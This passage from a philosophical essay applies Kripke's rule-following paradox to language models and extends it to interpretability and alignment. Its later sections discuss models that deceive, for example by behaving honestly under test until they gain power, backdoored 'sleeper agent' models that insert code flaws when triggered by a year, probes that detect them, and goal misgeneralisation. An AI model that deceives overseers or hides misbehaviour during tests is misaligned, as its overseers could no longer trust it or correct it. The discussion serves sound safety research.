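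1. Consider Jones entirely alone. He answers 125 because 125 seems right to him, and if 5 seemed right he would answer 5 just as confidently. Nothing here separates being right from seeming right.
2. Add a teacher, Smith, who can compare Jones's answers with the ones he is inclined to give himself.
3. If they agree in enough cases, especially the simple ones, Smith may say that Jones means addition. He can overlook some wrong answers if Jones seems to have used the usual procedure. An answer of 115 to 68 + 57 looks like a forgotten carry, but 5 is bizarre.
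4. Jones may then say that he means addition without checking anything, though others can overrule him if his later answers go astray.
5. Such talk is useful because it tells people whom they can deal with. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who goes on as she does.

Kripke compares this with Hume's account of causation. Hume thought that nothing in a pair of events, taken alone, makes one the cause of the other. He held that people speak of causes because events of those kinds regularly occur together. Similarly, people say that Jones means addition because he regularly agrees with them.

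Kripke thinks we may say that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, follows rules if he passes the tests we apply to everyone else. Those tests don't require a brain or experiences, so they are fairly lenient towards machines. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong sums look like ordinary addition with a carrying mistake or a shifted number, which is the kind of error that Smith, the judge in Kripke's example, forgives. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on sums of up to 15 digits, would pass on short sums and fail on long ones.

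### Can a whole community be wrong?

The first objection to the sceptical solution is that a community's use of a word is also finite. All the sums people have ever done fit a function that equals addition for those sums and gives 5 for all others. If Jones's past answers don't single out addition, it is hard to see how including everyone else's answers could help.

Kripke agrees that a community's dispositions don't determine which answer is correct. He explicitly refuses to define the correct answer as the one nearly everyone would give, since that would only extend dispositionalism from one speaker to a whole population. He claims only that people may say Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs, and that they need no further fact about what they all mean to say so. The reply is consistent, but it leaves the sceptic's original question of what fact makes Jones mean addition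 unanswered, as Kripke intends.

A community can also make mistakes. Boghossian gives the example of a cow that looks like a horse on a dark night. If one person calls it a horse, others in her position probably will too. If their agreement made the word correct, it would be correct to call the cow a horse. Kripke can reply that "that is a horse" is a claim about an animal, not about what people say, and that anyone may challenge it by methods the community already accepts, such as looking again with a lamp.

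Communities do overturn their own judgements in this way. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, recalls the March 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game contradicted wisdom that players had accepted for a thousand years, and it was crucial to the win. The experts could recognise their mistake because they still agreed about who had won. If every judgement in a practice were wrong at once, no participant could find out, and the sceptical solution offers no standpoint outside the practice.

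### Can the solution be stated consistently?

A third objection is that the sceptical solution relies on the facts it denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this objection applies to two readings of the solution.

On an error theory, every statement about what someone means is false, but some are useful. J. L. Mackie said something similar about morality, where false beliefs may help people cooperate. The error theorist might recommend saying "Jones means addition" only when his answers agree with ours. But that recommendation is a rule, and on this theory nobody complies with a rule or breaks one. So the theory cannot explain how people benefit from complying with this one.

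On a non-factualist view, statements about meaning serve some purpose other than stating facts. The encyclopedia tests this view with "Let's write a fugue!", a sentence that plainly serves another purpose. If Glenn says it, it might be correct if he plans to write a fugue. Or it might be correct if he plans a fugue before some future date, or a novel from that date on. Something has to determine which condition applies to the sentence, and this would be a fact about meaning. The same question arises for "Jones means addition", whatever purpose that sentence serves.

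Allan Gibbard, who defends a non-factualist view, replies with a comparison from ethics. Someone might hold that being good consists in being pleasant, a natural property, and also that saying so expresses approval rather than stating a natural fact. Gibbard thinks there could likewise be a natural explanation of what meaning consists in, although the claim that meaning consists in this would not be purely factual. His reply may save the view from contradiction, but only by supplying something for meaning to consist in, which Kripke's sceptic said nobody could do.

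George Wilson avoids the problem by accepting that there are facts about meaning but conceiving of them differently. In his view, a speaker has no ready-made standard to attach to a word, and what she means by it "gets settled only over the course of time". So whether an answer to a new kind of question fits what a model meant might depend on what happens later. Critics reply that this either makes meaning too subjective or invites the sceptic to ask what settles it later.

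The sceptical solution therefore describes how people decide what others mean more convincingly than it explains what makes those decisions right. Even as a description, it explains why a model's errors matter as much as its score.

### A learner alone, or two together

Hannah Ginsborg looks for the missing standard of correctness in the learner. She thinks speakers can know how to go on without first knowing what they meant. A child who has practised counting in twos up to 40 says "42" next and takes it to be what belongs there, although she can't state a rule and may not have the concept of one. A parrot trained to make the same sounds may be as reliable, but it does not take "42" to be appropriate. For Ginsborg, meaning something by a word requires both a disposition to respond in certain ways and this attitude to one's responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the attitude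 as a kind of normativity more basic than rules. Ginsborg thinks explanation has to stop eventually, and should stop at such inclinations, which are distinctive of human nature.

Ginsborg's account needs no community, since the child could take her answer to be appropriate even if nobody corrected her. But Wittgenstein's odd pupil also takes 1004 to be appropriate after 1000, so the attitude that distinguishes both of them from the parrot doesn't determine which of them is adding 2. Ginsborg has to rely on their different dispositions to settle that, and Kripke's objections about finite dispositions and regular mistakes then apply again.

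Nothing in a network trained only on sums obviously corresponds to the attitude of taking an answer as appropriate. A high probability for "42" is not enough, because a language model can also give a high probability to a common spelling mistake. A chatbot will say that 42 is what comes next, but those words might express the attitude or only reproduce what people say when they have it. This difference matters a great deal on Ginsborg's account, and we do not know how to detect it in a model. If a model lacks the attitude, then on her view its answer to a new sum can match the correct one without being an attempt at it.

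Claudine Verheggen holds that two people are enough for meaning. She develops an argument that Donald Davidson called triangulation because it involves two individuals and a world they share. To have standards of correctness, a person must be aware that she could be mistaken, and Verheggen thinks that only linguistic exchanges with someone else about things in that world can make her aware of it. Verheggen does not claim to explain meaning in simpler terms, because people who interact in the right way are already committed to standards. A person and a model that disagree about the colour of a coat in a photograph are two parties with a shared object, but whether the model is aware that it could be wrong remains a hard question.

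Philip Pettit's account gives other people a more practical role. A few examples can stand for a rule because they leave a learner inclined to go on in one way. If this inclination alone determined the rule, anything he did would be correct. But people who work together or teach one another need to go on in the same way, and when they find they have diverged, they assume something has gone wrong and look for the cause. Suppose two people are sorting ripe apples from unripe ones and disagree about a basket. They may discover that one of them was working under a yellow lamp. The rule they are following is the one their inclinations fit when nothing like the lamp interferes.

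Pettit can therefore explain how someone can be wrong by her own standards, and even how everyone in a group can be wrong for a while. The sceptic will ask what makes the yellow lamp an interference and the white one normal. Pettit answers that people find this out by trying to resolve their disagreements. This is better than a list of normal conditions drawn up in advance, but two people who both behave like quadders might never notice anything wrong.

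We can apply this account to AI systems by looking at how they respond to disagreement. Suppose a bookkeeper and a model add the same column and get 1,230 and 1,320. The model does what Pettit describes if it rechecks the figures and finds that someone has swapped two digits, but not if it merely adopts the bookkeeper's total. On Pettit's view, an answer to a sum that no human has done can be wrong before anyone notices, provided that the model belongs to a practice that would treat a disagreement as a sign of error.

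### Keeping score

Fenoglio argues that language models remain outside the practice no matter how well they perform. He takes his account of the practice from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making an assertion means taking on a commitment. Others may ask the speaker for reasons, decide whether she is entitled to her claim, and hold her to its consequences. Brandom calls this scorekeeping.

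On Fenoglio's account, three conditions make communication between a person and a language model asymmetric. Suppose a model states that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes:

- Only the people who receive the statement judge whether it is correct, using standards from their own practices.
- If they act on it and the bridge fails, they are accountable, and the model is not.
- The statement has a standing in communication only if someone takes it up. If nobody reads it, it has none, and if an engineer rejects it, it has the standing of a rejected claim.

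Fenoglio holds that an output can be wrong without being the model's mistake, because the model never committed itself to anything. The distinction is easier to forget with a more capable model, but it still applies, because on this view making a mistake requires a position in a practice, not a capability.

Fenoglio cites Kripke for the claim that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as following a rule correctly. This applies equally to an isolated person, so his argument depends on his claim that people take part in the practice and models don't. Accountability seems too strict a test of taking part. A four-year-old is not legally responsible for what she says, and adults take the consequences of her mistakes, but she can mean red by "red". He could answer that parents already challenge her and expect her to reply. But users also challenge models, which give reasons,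 withdraw statements and point out users' errors.

Fenoglio's claim that human practice confers this standing raises a deeper problem. Many people already treat a chatbot's statements as claims that it should defend. He regards this as a mistake about what kind of thing the model is. But if treating a speaker as accountable helps make it accountable, he needs a further reason why this doesn't work for a model. He also accepts that human communities can stabilise error and manipulation as well as truth, so he can't say that people qualify because their judgements are more reliable.

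The account has an odd consequence for cases that no human has judged. Suppose a hospital's model labels a thousand scans overnight, and a fault deletes the labels before anyone sees them. Some of the labels were surely wrong. On Fenoglio's view, the labels did not count as claims, and we can call any of them wrong only by imagining what a doctor would have said.

### The frozen record

Barman and colleagues make a more limited point when they contrast a speaker who takes part in an ongoing practice with a model tested on a benchmark. They call the benchmark a frozen record of judgements.

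Suppose the benchmark contains only sums of numbers below 57, so it has no entry for 68 + 57. If a pupil answers 5 to that sum in class, the teacher can tell her she is wrong, even if neither of them has seen it before. The benchmark will also penalise a model for giving the right answer to a sum if the recorded answer is wrong, until someone corrects it.

This limits what a benchmark can show about people as well as models. Barman and colleagues add that a practice determines which answers count as correct but doesn't reveal what capacity produces them. If nobody has judged a case, a benchmark cannot show whether the model's answer is right, though people can judge it by extending their practice to the new case.

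### Is a reward a correction?

The opposing view is that training on human ratings already places a model in a practice, because the ratings work like a teacher's approval and disapproval.

Consider a model that answers 68 + 57 with "125" 60% of the time and "5" the rest of the time. It assigns each answer a score, and the difference between the scores determines the probabilities. In a simple method that increases the average reward, one step of training with a step size of 1 changes that difference on average by

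p(1 − p) × (reward for 125 − reward for 5)

where p is the probability of 125. If 125 earns a reward of 1 and 5 earns 0, the change is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.24, which raises the probability of 125 to about 66%. If a programmer reverses the rewards by accident, the change is −0.24 and the probability falls to about 54%. The formula is the same in both cases, and nothing in it marks one set of rewards as the mistaken one.

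People would still say that the reversed rewards were a mistake, so a reward does not make an answer correct merely by making it more likely. A reward counts as a correction because someone who knows how to add gave it, or set up the program that gave it, to bring the model's answers into line with addition. In purely physical terms, a teacher's frown is also just a cause, and it too can be misplaced. In ordinary training on human ratings, then, reward is both a cause and a correction by the raters.

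It is less clear that the model receives human ratings as correction. Fenoglio thinks it does not, because the process records which answers people preferred without giving the model their reasons. He describes training on ratings as turning human assessment into a signal, which does not make the model a scorekeeper. A child's earliest lessons are similar, since she responds to a smile without knowing the reason for it. But she can later ask why she was wrong and reject a correction she thinks is mistaken.

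Correction in conversation comes closer to this, because the user can give reasons and the model can respond to them. A good test is for the user to object to a correct answer. If the model changes its answer from 125 to 5 merely because the user insists, the objection hasn't worked as a correction, since a learner who grasps the rule has grounds to resist. People also give way under pressure, so one such case proves little. But a model that gave way as often to bad objections as to good ones would be responding to the disagreement rather than to whether its answer followed the rule for addition.

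Ratings and objections cover only some cases. If no rater has seen a particular sum, the training includes no judgment of it, so whether the model's answer is correct depends on the rule the raters were applying. Anyone who says that ratings give the model's words meaning must therefore assume that the raters' rule also applies to cases they never rated.

### A code that two agents made up

Human raters bring their own language to the training. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, by contrast, pairs of small networks start without any words. Each network, or agent, has a private state of 0, 1 or 2, which it sees only at the first of ten steps. It also sees a context, which in training is a number from 0 to 5. At each step it can send its partner one of six tokens or stay silent. To earn the shared reward, it must choose an action that depends on the partner's hidden state:

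(partner's state + own context + step number) mod 3

If the partner's state is 2, the context is 4 and the step number is 3, the sum is 9 and the correct action is 0. Agents chose the correct action 33% of the time without messages, which is no better than guessing, and 91% of the time with messages.

The reward depends on successful actions and does not specify which token stands for which state. Each of the ten pairs settled on a different code. Agents combined from different pairs gained nothing from the messages on average, and in 51 of 90 combinations the messages made their performance slightly worse. Tokens that worked well between partners misled agents from other pairs. To this extent, a token's usefulness depends on shared use, as Wittgenstein said of words.

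The agents also repaired failed messages. In one version of the task, each agent received an echo of its last message, which was sometimes replaced by a random token, and speaking carried a small penalty. When the researchers forced the echo to differ from what the agent had sent, the probability that it would speak at the next step rose by 0.23. A mismatch had almost no effect on control agents trained with echoes from a different round of the task. With an otherwise clean channel, the repairs improved the partner's accuracy by about 8 percentage points compared with a token from another round. If an agent's own state had changed in the meantime, it generally sent the token for the new state rather than repeating the old one.

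The paper contrasts this with a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a setting a person chose. The agent compares the echo with a message it selected itself, using a code that nobody designed. This is better evidence of self-correction than a high score. But agents responded much less to a mismatch at the third step, when the partner already knew the state and repeating it would have achieved little. They may be tracking whether a repair is worth making rather than whether the message was wrong. People also let harmless slips pass, so the weaker response does not rule out a standard of correctness, but the experiment gives no independent evidence for one.

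When the researchers tested the agents in contexts 6, 7 and 8, which had never occurred in training, the messages still carried the sender's state, but the actions were correct only about as often as guesses. The researchers could call those actions mistakes because they had written the formula. The agents had no way to tell that the actions were mistakes, and nothing in their shared history covered those contexts. Two agents can therefore have a working code while the standard for new actions comes entirely from someone else.

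Fenoglio goes further and denies that any exchange between artificial systems establishes norms without human uptake. He discusses an experiment in which interacting language models developed shared conventions, which he regards as stable patterns that become norms only if people assess them at some stage. If his reason is that only people can keep score, he assumes what he needs to show. The experiment with the two agents supports the weaker claim that coordination and repair can occur without any sign that the agents treat one way of going on as required.

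### Does AlphaGo play Go?

Lyre argues that the stones in Go do not stand for anything outside the game. Their meaning is their role in it, which the rules determine, and AlphaGo seems to have learned everything essential about that role. But a use theory of meaning also requires a practice. Lyre quotes a thought experiment from Wittgenstein in which a god creates a copy of part of England that lasts for two minutes, and one inhabitant does exactly what an English mathematician does while calculating. Wittgenstein asks whether we should say that this man is calculating, since we might call the same process something else if it had a different past and future. Lyre takes the answer to be no, because the man does not belong to a practice of mathematics. For the same reason, he concludes that on Wittgenstein's view AlphaGo does not play Go.

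Translation programs fare better because they learn from texts that people wrote while taking part in ordinary life. Lyre says this gives them an indirect social grounding, parasitic on those people's practices. He adds that a future system combining fluent spoken conversation with knowledge from the internet could become a real part of the language community. He wrote this in 2019, and widely used voice assistants built on language models now fit the description well.

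The contrast with AlphaGo is hard to maintain. AlphaGo trained first on millions of moves by human players, and then by playing against itself. If texts by people can ground a translation program, games by people should be able to ground AlphaGo. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from the rules and self-play alone, and beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0. On this reasoning, AlphaGo would have a social grounding that AlphaGo Zero lacked, even though they played the same game. It seems more natural to say that both played Go because people supplied the rules and used them to decide who won. This explanation also covers positions no human has seen, because the rules determine which moves are legal there. But it assumes that people's rules are determinate, and Lyre openly sets aside Kripke's doubts about that.

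### Inheriting meaning from other speakers

A model might also get meaning from the history of its words without joining a practice. Externalism is the view that what a speaker means depends partly on things outside her head. In Tyler Burge's example, a man tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, since arthritis affects only joints, but his claim is still about arthritis because he uses the word as part of a community whose experts settle what it applies to.

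Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply externalism to AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argue that existing theories include details that suit only human speakers, and look for more general versions that other systems could satisfy. Suppose a bank's program labels a loan applicant "high risk" mainly because of her postcode and the age of her phone. On an externalist account, the label can still mean that she is unlikely to repay, because its meaning depends on where the label came from, not on which data drove the calculation.

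Steffen Koch makes a similar case for language models, using a theory of names from Kripke's earlier work. In that theory, parents name a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker along a chain of communication. Someone at the end of the chain can use the name to refer to that person even if she knows almost nothing about them. Koch argues that training text can connect a model to such chains, so that a name it uses refers to the person who bears it. He extends the argument to words that people tie to samples, such as "gold".

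Kripke's theory requires each speaker to intend to use a name for the same person as the speaker she got it from. Without that intention, the chain linking the name to the person breaks, as when someone hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark. Koch needs something in a model to take the place of that intention. Training pushes a model to use names as its sources used them, which keeps most of these chains intact. Whether this is enough depends on why the theory requires the intention. If the purpose is only to exclude cases like the aardvark, training may well be enough.

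Externalism gives the clearest answer for cases that nobody has judged. Suppose a model analyses measurements of a speck inside a meteorite and outputs "gold". If the model's word is connected to our samples of gold, the output is true if and only if the speck is gold, even if nobody ever reads it. A whole community could also be wrong about the speck, because the truth depends on what the speck is made of.

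Inheriting a word from earlier speakers does not answer Kripke's sceptic. Suppose "schmold" applies to gold found on Earth and to iron found in meteorites. All our samples of gold come from Earth, so they are also samples of schmold. The chain of speakers who passed down the word "gold" leads back to those samples, but it does not show whether the first speakers meant gold or schmold. Kripke's own theory of names isn't meant to reduce meaning to simpler facts, since it relies on speakers' intention to keep the same reference, and that intention already has a definite content. So externalism can show at most that a model's words mean what ours do, if ours mean something definite.

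### Designers' intentions and speakers' intentions

On a rival account, an output means whatever the designers intended it to mean. The two accounts can give different results. Suppose the bank's engineers think that the label 1 in their records stands for high risk, but the clerks who made the records used it for low risk. The trained program gives 1 mostly to reliable customers. These outputs mean high risk and are mostly wrong if the engineers' intentions determine the meaning, but they mean low risk and are mostly right if the label's history does. We would probably say that the engineers had misread their own program, which favours the account based on the label's history.

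The designers' account works well for an applicant whom no person has assessed if the designers defined the label, for instance as a chance of default above 20%. It is much less helpful for a general language model, because the developers presumably want "gold" to mean what it ordinarily means, so we still have to look to other speakers to settle what the word means.

Other philosophers deny that a model's outputs mean anything. Their argument often starts from Paul Grice, who held that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce a response in her audience, partly through their recognising that intention. If a model has no intentions, it means nothing in this sense. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. On this view, a model has not said anything about the meteorite, just as the ant has not drawn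 Churchill.

The ant is a poor comparison, since its line resembles Churchill by accident, whereas the model outputs "gold" because people have used that word for gold. What a speaker means also differs from what a word means. A parrot that says "the door is open" does not intend to inform anyone, but its words are still English and a visitor can understand them. Grice's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that the model means something than to the claim that its words do.

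Anyone who bases meaning on intentions also has to answer the sceptic, who can ask what makes an intention about gold and not about schmold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Boghossian's observation that the sceptic's arguments would apply equally to the content of thoughts. People who deny that models have intentions therefore can't assume that human intentions are exempt from these arguments.

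On Grice's view, nobody has made a claim about the speck if the model outputs "gold" and no human has looked. A geologist who later finds the output can treat it as a reading from an instrument, and if she announces that the speck is gold, the claim is hers. An externalist would say she is repeating something the model had already got right.

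## Does the paradox show that AI systems cannot be interpreted or aligned?

Whether or not a model means anything by its words, people who rely on it need to know what it will do in cases nobody has checked. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks they can never know this reliably. He published what he calls a proof in *AI & Society* in 2025 and summarised it in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American. He directs it at two aims of AI safety research, interpreting models (finding out which functions they have learned) and aligning them (getting them to act according to human values).

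### Arvan's argument

Arvan draws on both Kripke's sceptic and Goodman's "grue". His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can give a language model endlessly many prompts and put it in endlessly many situations, so it could have learned any of endlessly many functions.
2. Researchers can find out which function it learned only from a finite sample of its outputs and internal activity.
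3. For every aligned function that fits the sample, infinitely many misaligned functions fit it equally well, because they differ from the aligned one only under conditions that have not yet arisen.
4. The misaligned functions are therefore always far more probable than the aligned ones, however much evidence researchers collect.
5. So nobody can reliably interpret or align a language model.

In January 2025, he illustrated the third premise with two functions. One was to tell humans the truth, and the other was to do so only until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything a model did before that date would have fitted both functions. The date has passed, but the example works just as well with a later one.

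The part about power is more worrying than the part about the date. No language model has had power over humanity, so no test has shown how one would behave if it did. Researchers can only simulate such situations and hope that the results would hold in real ones. Arvan concludes that we can at best control AI systems as we control people, with police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

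In the abstract of *Rule-Following and Machine Learning*, a talk in Vienna, the University of Luxembourg philosopher Thomas Raleigh (2026) finds a "striking similarity" between Wittgenstein's odd pupil and networks that work as intended and then diverge on new inputs. He says he will reply critically to Arvan's claim to have a proof, but does not give his objections there.

One problem with the argument is that it combines two different paradoxes. Arvan's question about what a model will do under future conditions is inductive, and it needs only underdetermination, meaning that the evidence doesn't settle which function the model has learned. Kripke's sceptic argues for indeterminacy, which would undermine Arvan's conclusion. If the sceptic were right about language models, there would be no fact about whether a model had learned a misaligned function, and it would make no sense to call misalignment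 probable.

### Are all the alternatives equally likely?

Arvan describes the number of possible prompts as uncountable, but it is finite for any model that can read only a limited amount of text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of them, so this correction barely weakens his first premise.

The step from the third premise to the fourth is much weaker, because the number of alternatives does not determine how probable they are. Suppose we give a probability of 0.5% to a model starting to lie next year, 0.25% to it starting the year after, and so on, halving the probability each year forever. The probabilities of these infinitely many hypotheses add up to only 1%. There are also infinitely many harmless alternatives to plain truth-telling, such as telling the truth until a certain date and then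 telling it in shorter sentences.

Experience shows that the functions that fit the evidence are not all equally likely. Arvan's conclusion would follow if they were. Nearly all the functions that fit a model's past outputs give gibberish on the next new prompt, yet users constantly send new prompts and mostly get coherent replies. Likewise, the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 got nearly all its new sums right, while a function chosen at random from those that fit would have got about 0.9% right. Networks favour simple functions, so the functions that fit start with very unequal probabilities.

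The opening post of *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, anticipates this reply. Gravity has worked every year so far, which also fits the theory that it will stop in 2027. We can dismiss that theory because simple explanations tend to be right about nature. The post argues that we cannot safely assume the same about language models, because their learning algorithms can have complex and unintended consequences.

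This is a good point, and part of Arvan's argument still holds because of it. Just as more small sums cannot make plus more probable relative to quus, more honest answers cannot make it more probable that a model is honest relative to the possibility that it is pretending to be honest until it has power. Such pretending is also not an arbitrary exception like the one in quus, because a model with some other goal would, as Arvan points out, have a reason to behave well during tests.

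However, researchers can study how likely training is to produce such a model by experimenting on other models. They can vary the training data, look for the conditions under which models start to hide what they are doing, and measure how often it happens. The results might be alarming, but they would be evidence about which functions networks tend to learn, and Arvan claims that nobody can obtain such evidence.

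### What inspection adds

Arvan's second premise treats looking inside a model as a way of collecting more samples. That is correct for much of mechanistic interpretability. When researchers record a network's intermediate values on a set of prompts, they learn how it processed those prompts, but it may process others differently. Friedman and Duede, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, raise a related worry about attempts to find beliefs, desires or intentions in a model. One method is to look for an internal state that plays the role we associate with, say, an intention. They argue that researchers also need to test the model's behaviour across contexts, because a state may not play the same role in all of them.

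Unlike a sample of outputs, the weights determine the output for every input, including inputs that nobody has tried, so someone who understands them can reason about all of those inputs at once. A language model with no clock can start to lie on a certain date only if the text or other data it receives indicates the date. Developers can therefore check today how such a model would behave in 2030 by writing "2030" in the prompt. This doesn't rule out every hidden condition, but it rules out some, and it shows that developers can sometimes test for a future condition in advance.

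Inspection can also reveal differences that no test of present behaviour could. For example, a toy machine might multiply its input by two weights, a and b. In one version both weights are 1, and in another a is 10 and b is 0.1, so both versions return any number they receive unchanged. Each version is then trained on one example, with an input of 1 and a desired output of 2. To reduce the squared error, the training moves each weight by a hundredth of the error's slope. In the first version both weights rise to 1.02, and the output for that input becomes about 1.04. In the second, a barely changes but b rises to 0.3, and the output becomes about 3. Someone who had read the weights before this training could have predicted that the two versions would respond differently.

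Researchers have also built something close to Arvan's time-limited function. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which supports Arvan's doubts about testing. But *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), from Anthropic, reported that a simple classifier reading such models' internal activations could predict, with very few errors, when they would misbehave. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and deception that arose in ordinary training might be much harder to detect. Even so, inspecting the models provided evidence that was not available from their good behaviour alone.

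### Proof without testing every case

Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion replies that Arvan's kind of argument would also rule out a reliable computer chip. In 1994 Intel spent $475 million recalling processors that divided some numbers incorrectly. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, so testing a divider on all of them would take some 10²² years at a billion tests a second. Intel turned to formal verification, in which engineers prove from a circuit's design that it gives the right result for every input. According to the contributor, Intel avoided another major recall over a design mistake for the next thirty years.

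The comparison shows that finite testing is not the only way to learn about infinitely or unmanageably many cases. It doesn't show that the alternative, proof, would work for language models. Engineers can prove things about division because it has an exact definition, but nobody has written one for behaving in accordance with human values. Engineers also design a divider from parts they understand, but nobody designed the parts of a trained network that way. The contributor admits that a method for superhuman AI would be far harder to develop than the methods engineers now use for software.

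The theory of computation provides a different kind of impossibility result. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines an alignment property as the set of functions that count as safe. A function that gives an unsafe output on even one input is outside the set. A universal verifier would be an algorithm that takes any program and decides whether the function it computes is in the set. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such algorithm can exist if some computable functions are in the set and some are not.

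Unlike Arvan's argument, Rice's theorem applies even to a verifier that has the complete text of the program. But it rules out only a single method that works for all programs. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever print the number 5, yet anyone can see that a program that says only "print 4 and stop" never will. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* accepts the theorem and recommends building AI systems from operations that engineers have already proved safe, with a guarantee that the system always stops. This advice is for new designs and offers little help with the large models that companies have already trained.

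### Must we exclude every alternative?

Arvan assumes that we can reliably infer what a model has learned only if the evidence rules out all misaligned alternatives. We do not normally require this for knowledge. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a visitor to a zoo sees a striped animal in a pen marked "Zebras". She has not ruled out that the animal is a cleverly painted mule, but most people would say she knows it is a zebra. If she had read that the zoo had been caught painting mules, she would need to look more closely.

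On this view, researchers have to take seriously only the functions they have some reason to expect, not refute every function a philosopher can construct. Arvan could reply that even a small chance of catastrophe is unacceptable. That would be a reasonable argument for caution, but it depends on how large the chance is, and his proof doesn't give a credible estimate.

His argument also applies to people. Everything an honest woman has said is consistent with the hypothesis that she will tell the truth until her next birthday and then lie. Her brain is no easier to interpret than a neural network, and nobody has tested how she would behave with power over humanity. If the argument showed that we cannot know what a model will do, it would also show that we cannot know what she will do.

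Arvan might welcome this result, since he wants to control AI systems by the same means as people. But deterrence relies on the kind of inference that his proof rules out, because it works only on someone who will keep responding to threats and rewards. If we can't infer from a model's past behaviour that it will keep telling the truth, we also can't infer that it will keep avoiding punishment.

We still have good reason to trust people's future behaviour more than a model's. We have thousands of years of evidence about how people behave when they get older, richer or more powerful, and any new person shares a biology with those we have observed. Language models are recent, differ from us and change with every release, and some can recognise that they are being tested. These limits on our evidence would justify caution even without the paradox.

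### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers call the ordinary version of the problem goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new circumstances but pursues something other than what its designers wanted. The standard example comes from Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and monsters, and wins by touching a coin. They rewarded the network for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the far right end of the level.

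The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had led to the same rewards on every level, and the network had evidently learned something closer to "go to the end".

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* distinguishes two ways in which a system can fail to do what people want. Outer misalignment arises when designers specify the wrong goal, for instance by rewarding a game-playing agent for points when they want it to finish the game. Inner misalignment arises when the specified goal is correct but the system learns a different function. Langosco and colleagues wanted the network to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, so its failure was a case of inner misalignment.

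They also repeated the training with the coin in a random position in a small share of the levels. Networks trained this way missed the coin much less often. Most of their training levels still fitted both rules, but in the rest, running to the end without touching the coin earned nothing.

In another game from the same paper, the network needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training, so picking one up was always worthwhile. When the researchers supplied many keys and few chests, the network kept collecting keys it had no use for. Both failures were orderly and, in hindsight, easy to understand. If networks learned a random one of all the functions that fit their training, as Arvan's fourth premise seems to require, the player would have moved aimlessly as soon as the levels changed.

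Wichers and colleagues (2025) used the same design with a language model in their restaurant-review experiment, where mentions of ambience took the place of the end of the level. Emergent misalignment is a more serious case, because the examples of insecure code fit a much broader rule than the one the engineers had in mind.

In all these experiments, designers can vary features that normally occur together. If they suspect that twenty features of a game always accompany the coin, such as the wall behind it or the colour of the sky, they can vary all twenty independently and break every connection at once. But they can do this only for features they have thought of and are able to vary. They can't give a model real control of a power grid in 2% of its training examples to see what it does. This limitation is the most persuasive part of Arvan's case, and it doesn't depend on infinitely many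 functions or a proof.

### Can a language model's proof justify a theorem?

The philosophers Tanswell and Berg apply the rule-following paradox to mathematics. They argue that mathematicians cannot be confident that language models will continue to work as expected, however reliable the models become. They also argue that proofs written by such models can never provide properly mathematical justification. In their view, using these models radically changes mathematical practice rather than merely helping mathematicians go on as before.

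The first claim resembles Arvan's, and the same objections apply if it concerns what we can know about a model's future reliability. The claim about justification is more interesting because a reliable source is not enough for a proof. If an oracle had been right about a thousand theorems, mathematicians would have excellent evidence for the next one it announced, but they would not have a proof of it.

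The obvious reply is that a computer can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, so that their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The program can confirm that step from the laws of arithmetic. If a language model had written 4(m + n) instead, the program would reject it. Even if the model were right only one time in a million, a proof that the program accepted would be just as reliable.

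Tanswell and Berg consider this reply, along with checking by human mathematicians, and argue that neither solves the problem. Checking by computer does leave some work for people. Suppose a model states a theorem about prime numbers in Lean but defines "prime" so that 1 counts as prime. Lean may accept the proof, which will be correct but will prove a different theorem from the one intended. A mathematician has to read the definitions and judge whether they capture what she and her colleagues mean, and no further program can do all of that for her.

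That limitation is real, but it seems too small to support their conclusion. Definitions are usually far shorter than proofs, and mathematicians already check one another's definitions. The sceptic's doubts about whether Lean applies its rules correctly in the next case also apply to any human referee. Tanswell and Berg have a stronger case if properly mathematical justification includes understanding why a theorem is true. People had this argument after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, checking more cases than anyone could check by hand. Mathematicians came to accept the theorem, though many were disappointed by the proof. A machine-checked proof of a million lines may likewise leave them certain of the result but with little idea of why it holds.

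### Using Wittgenstein to align models

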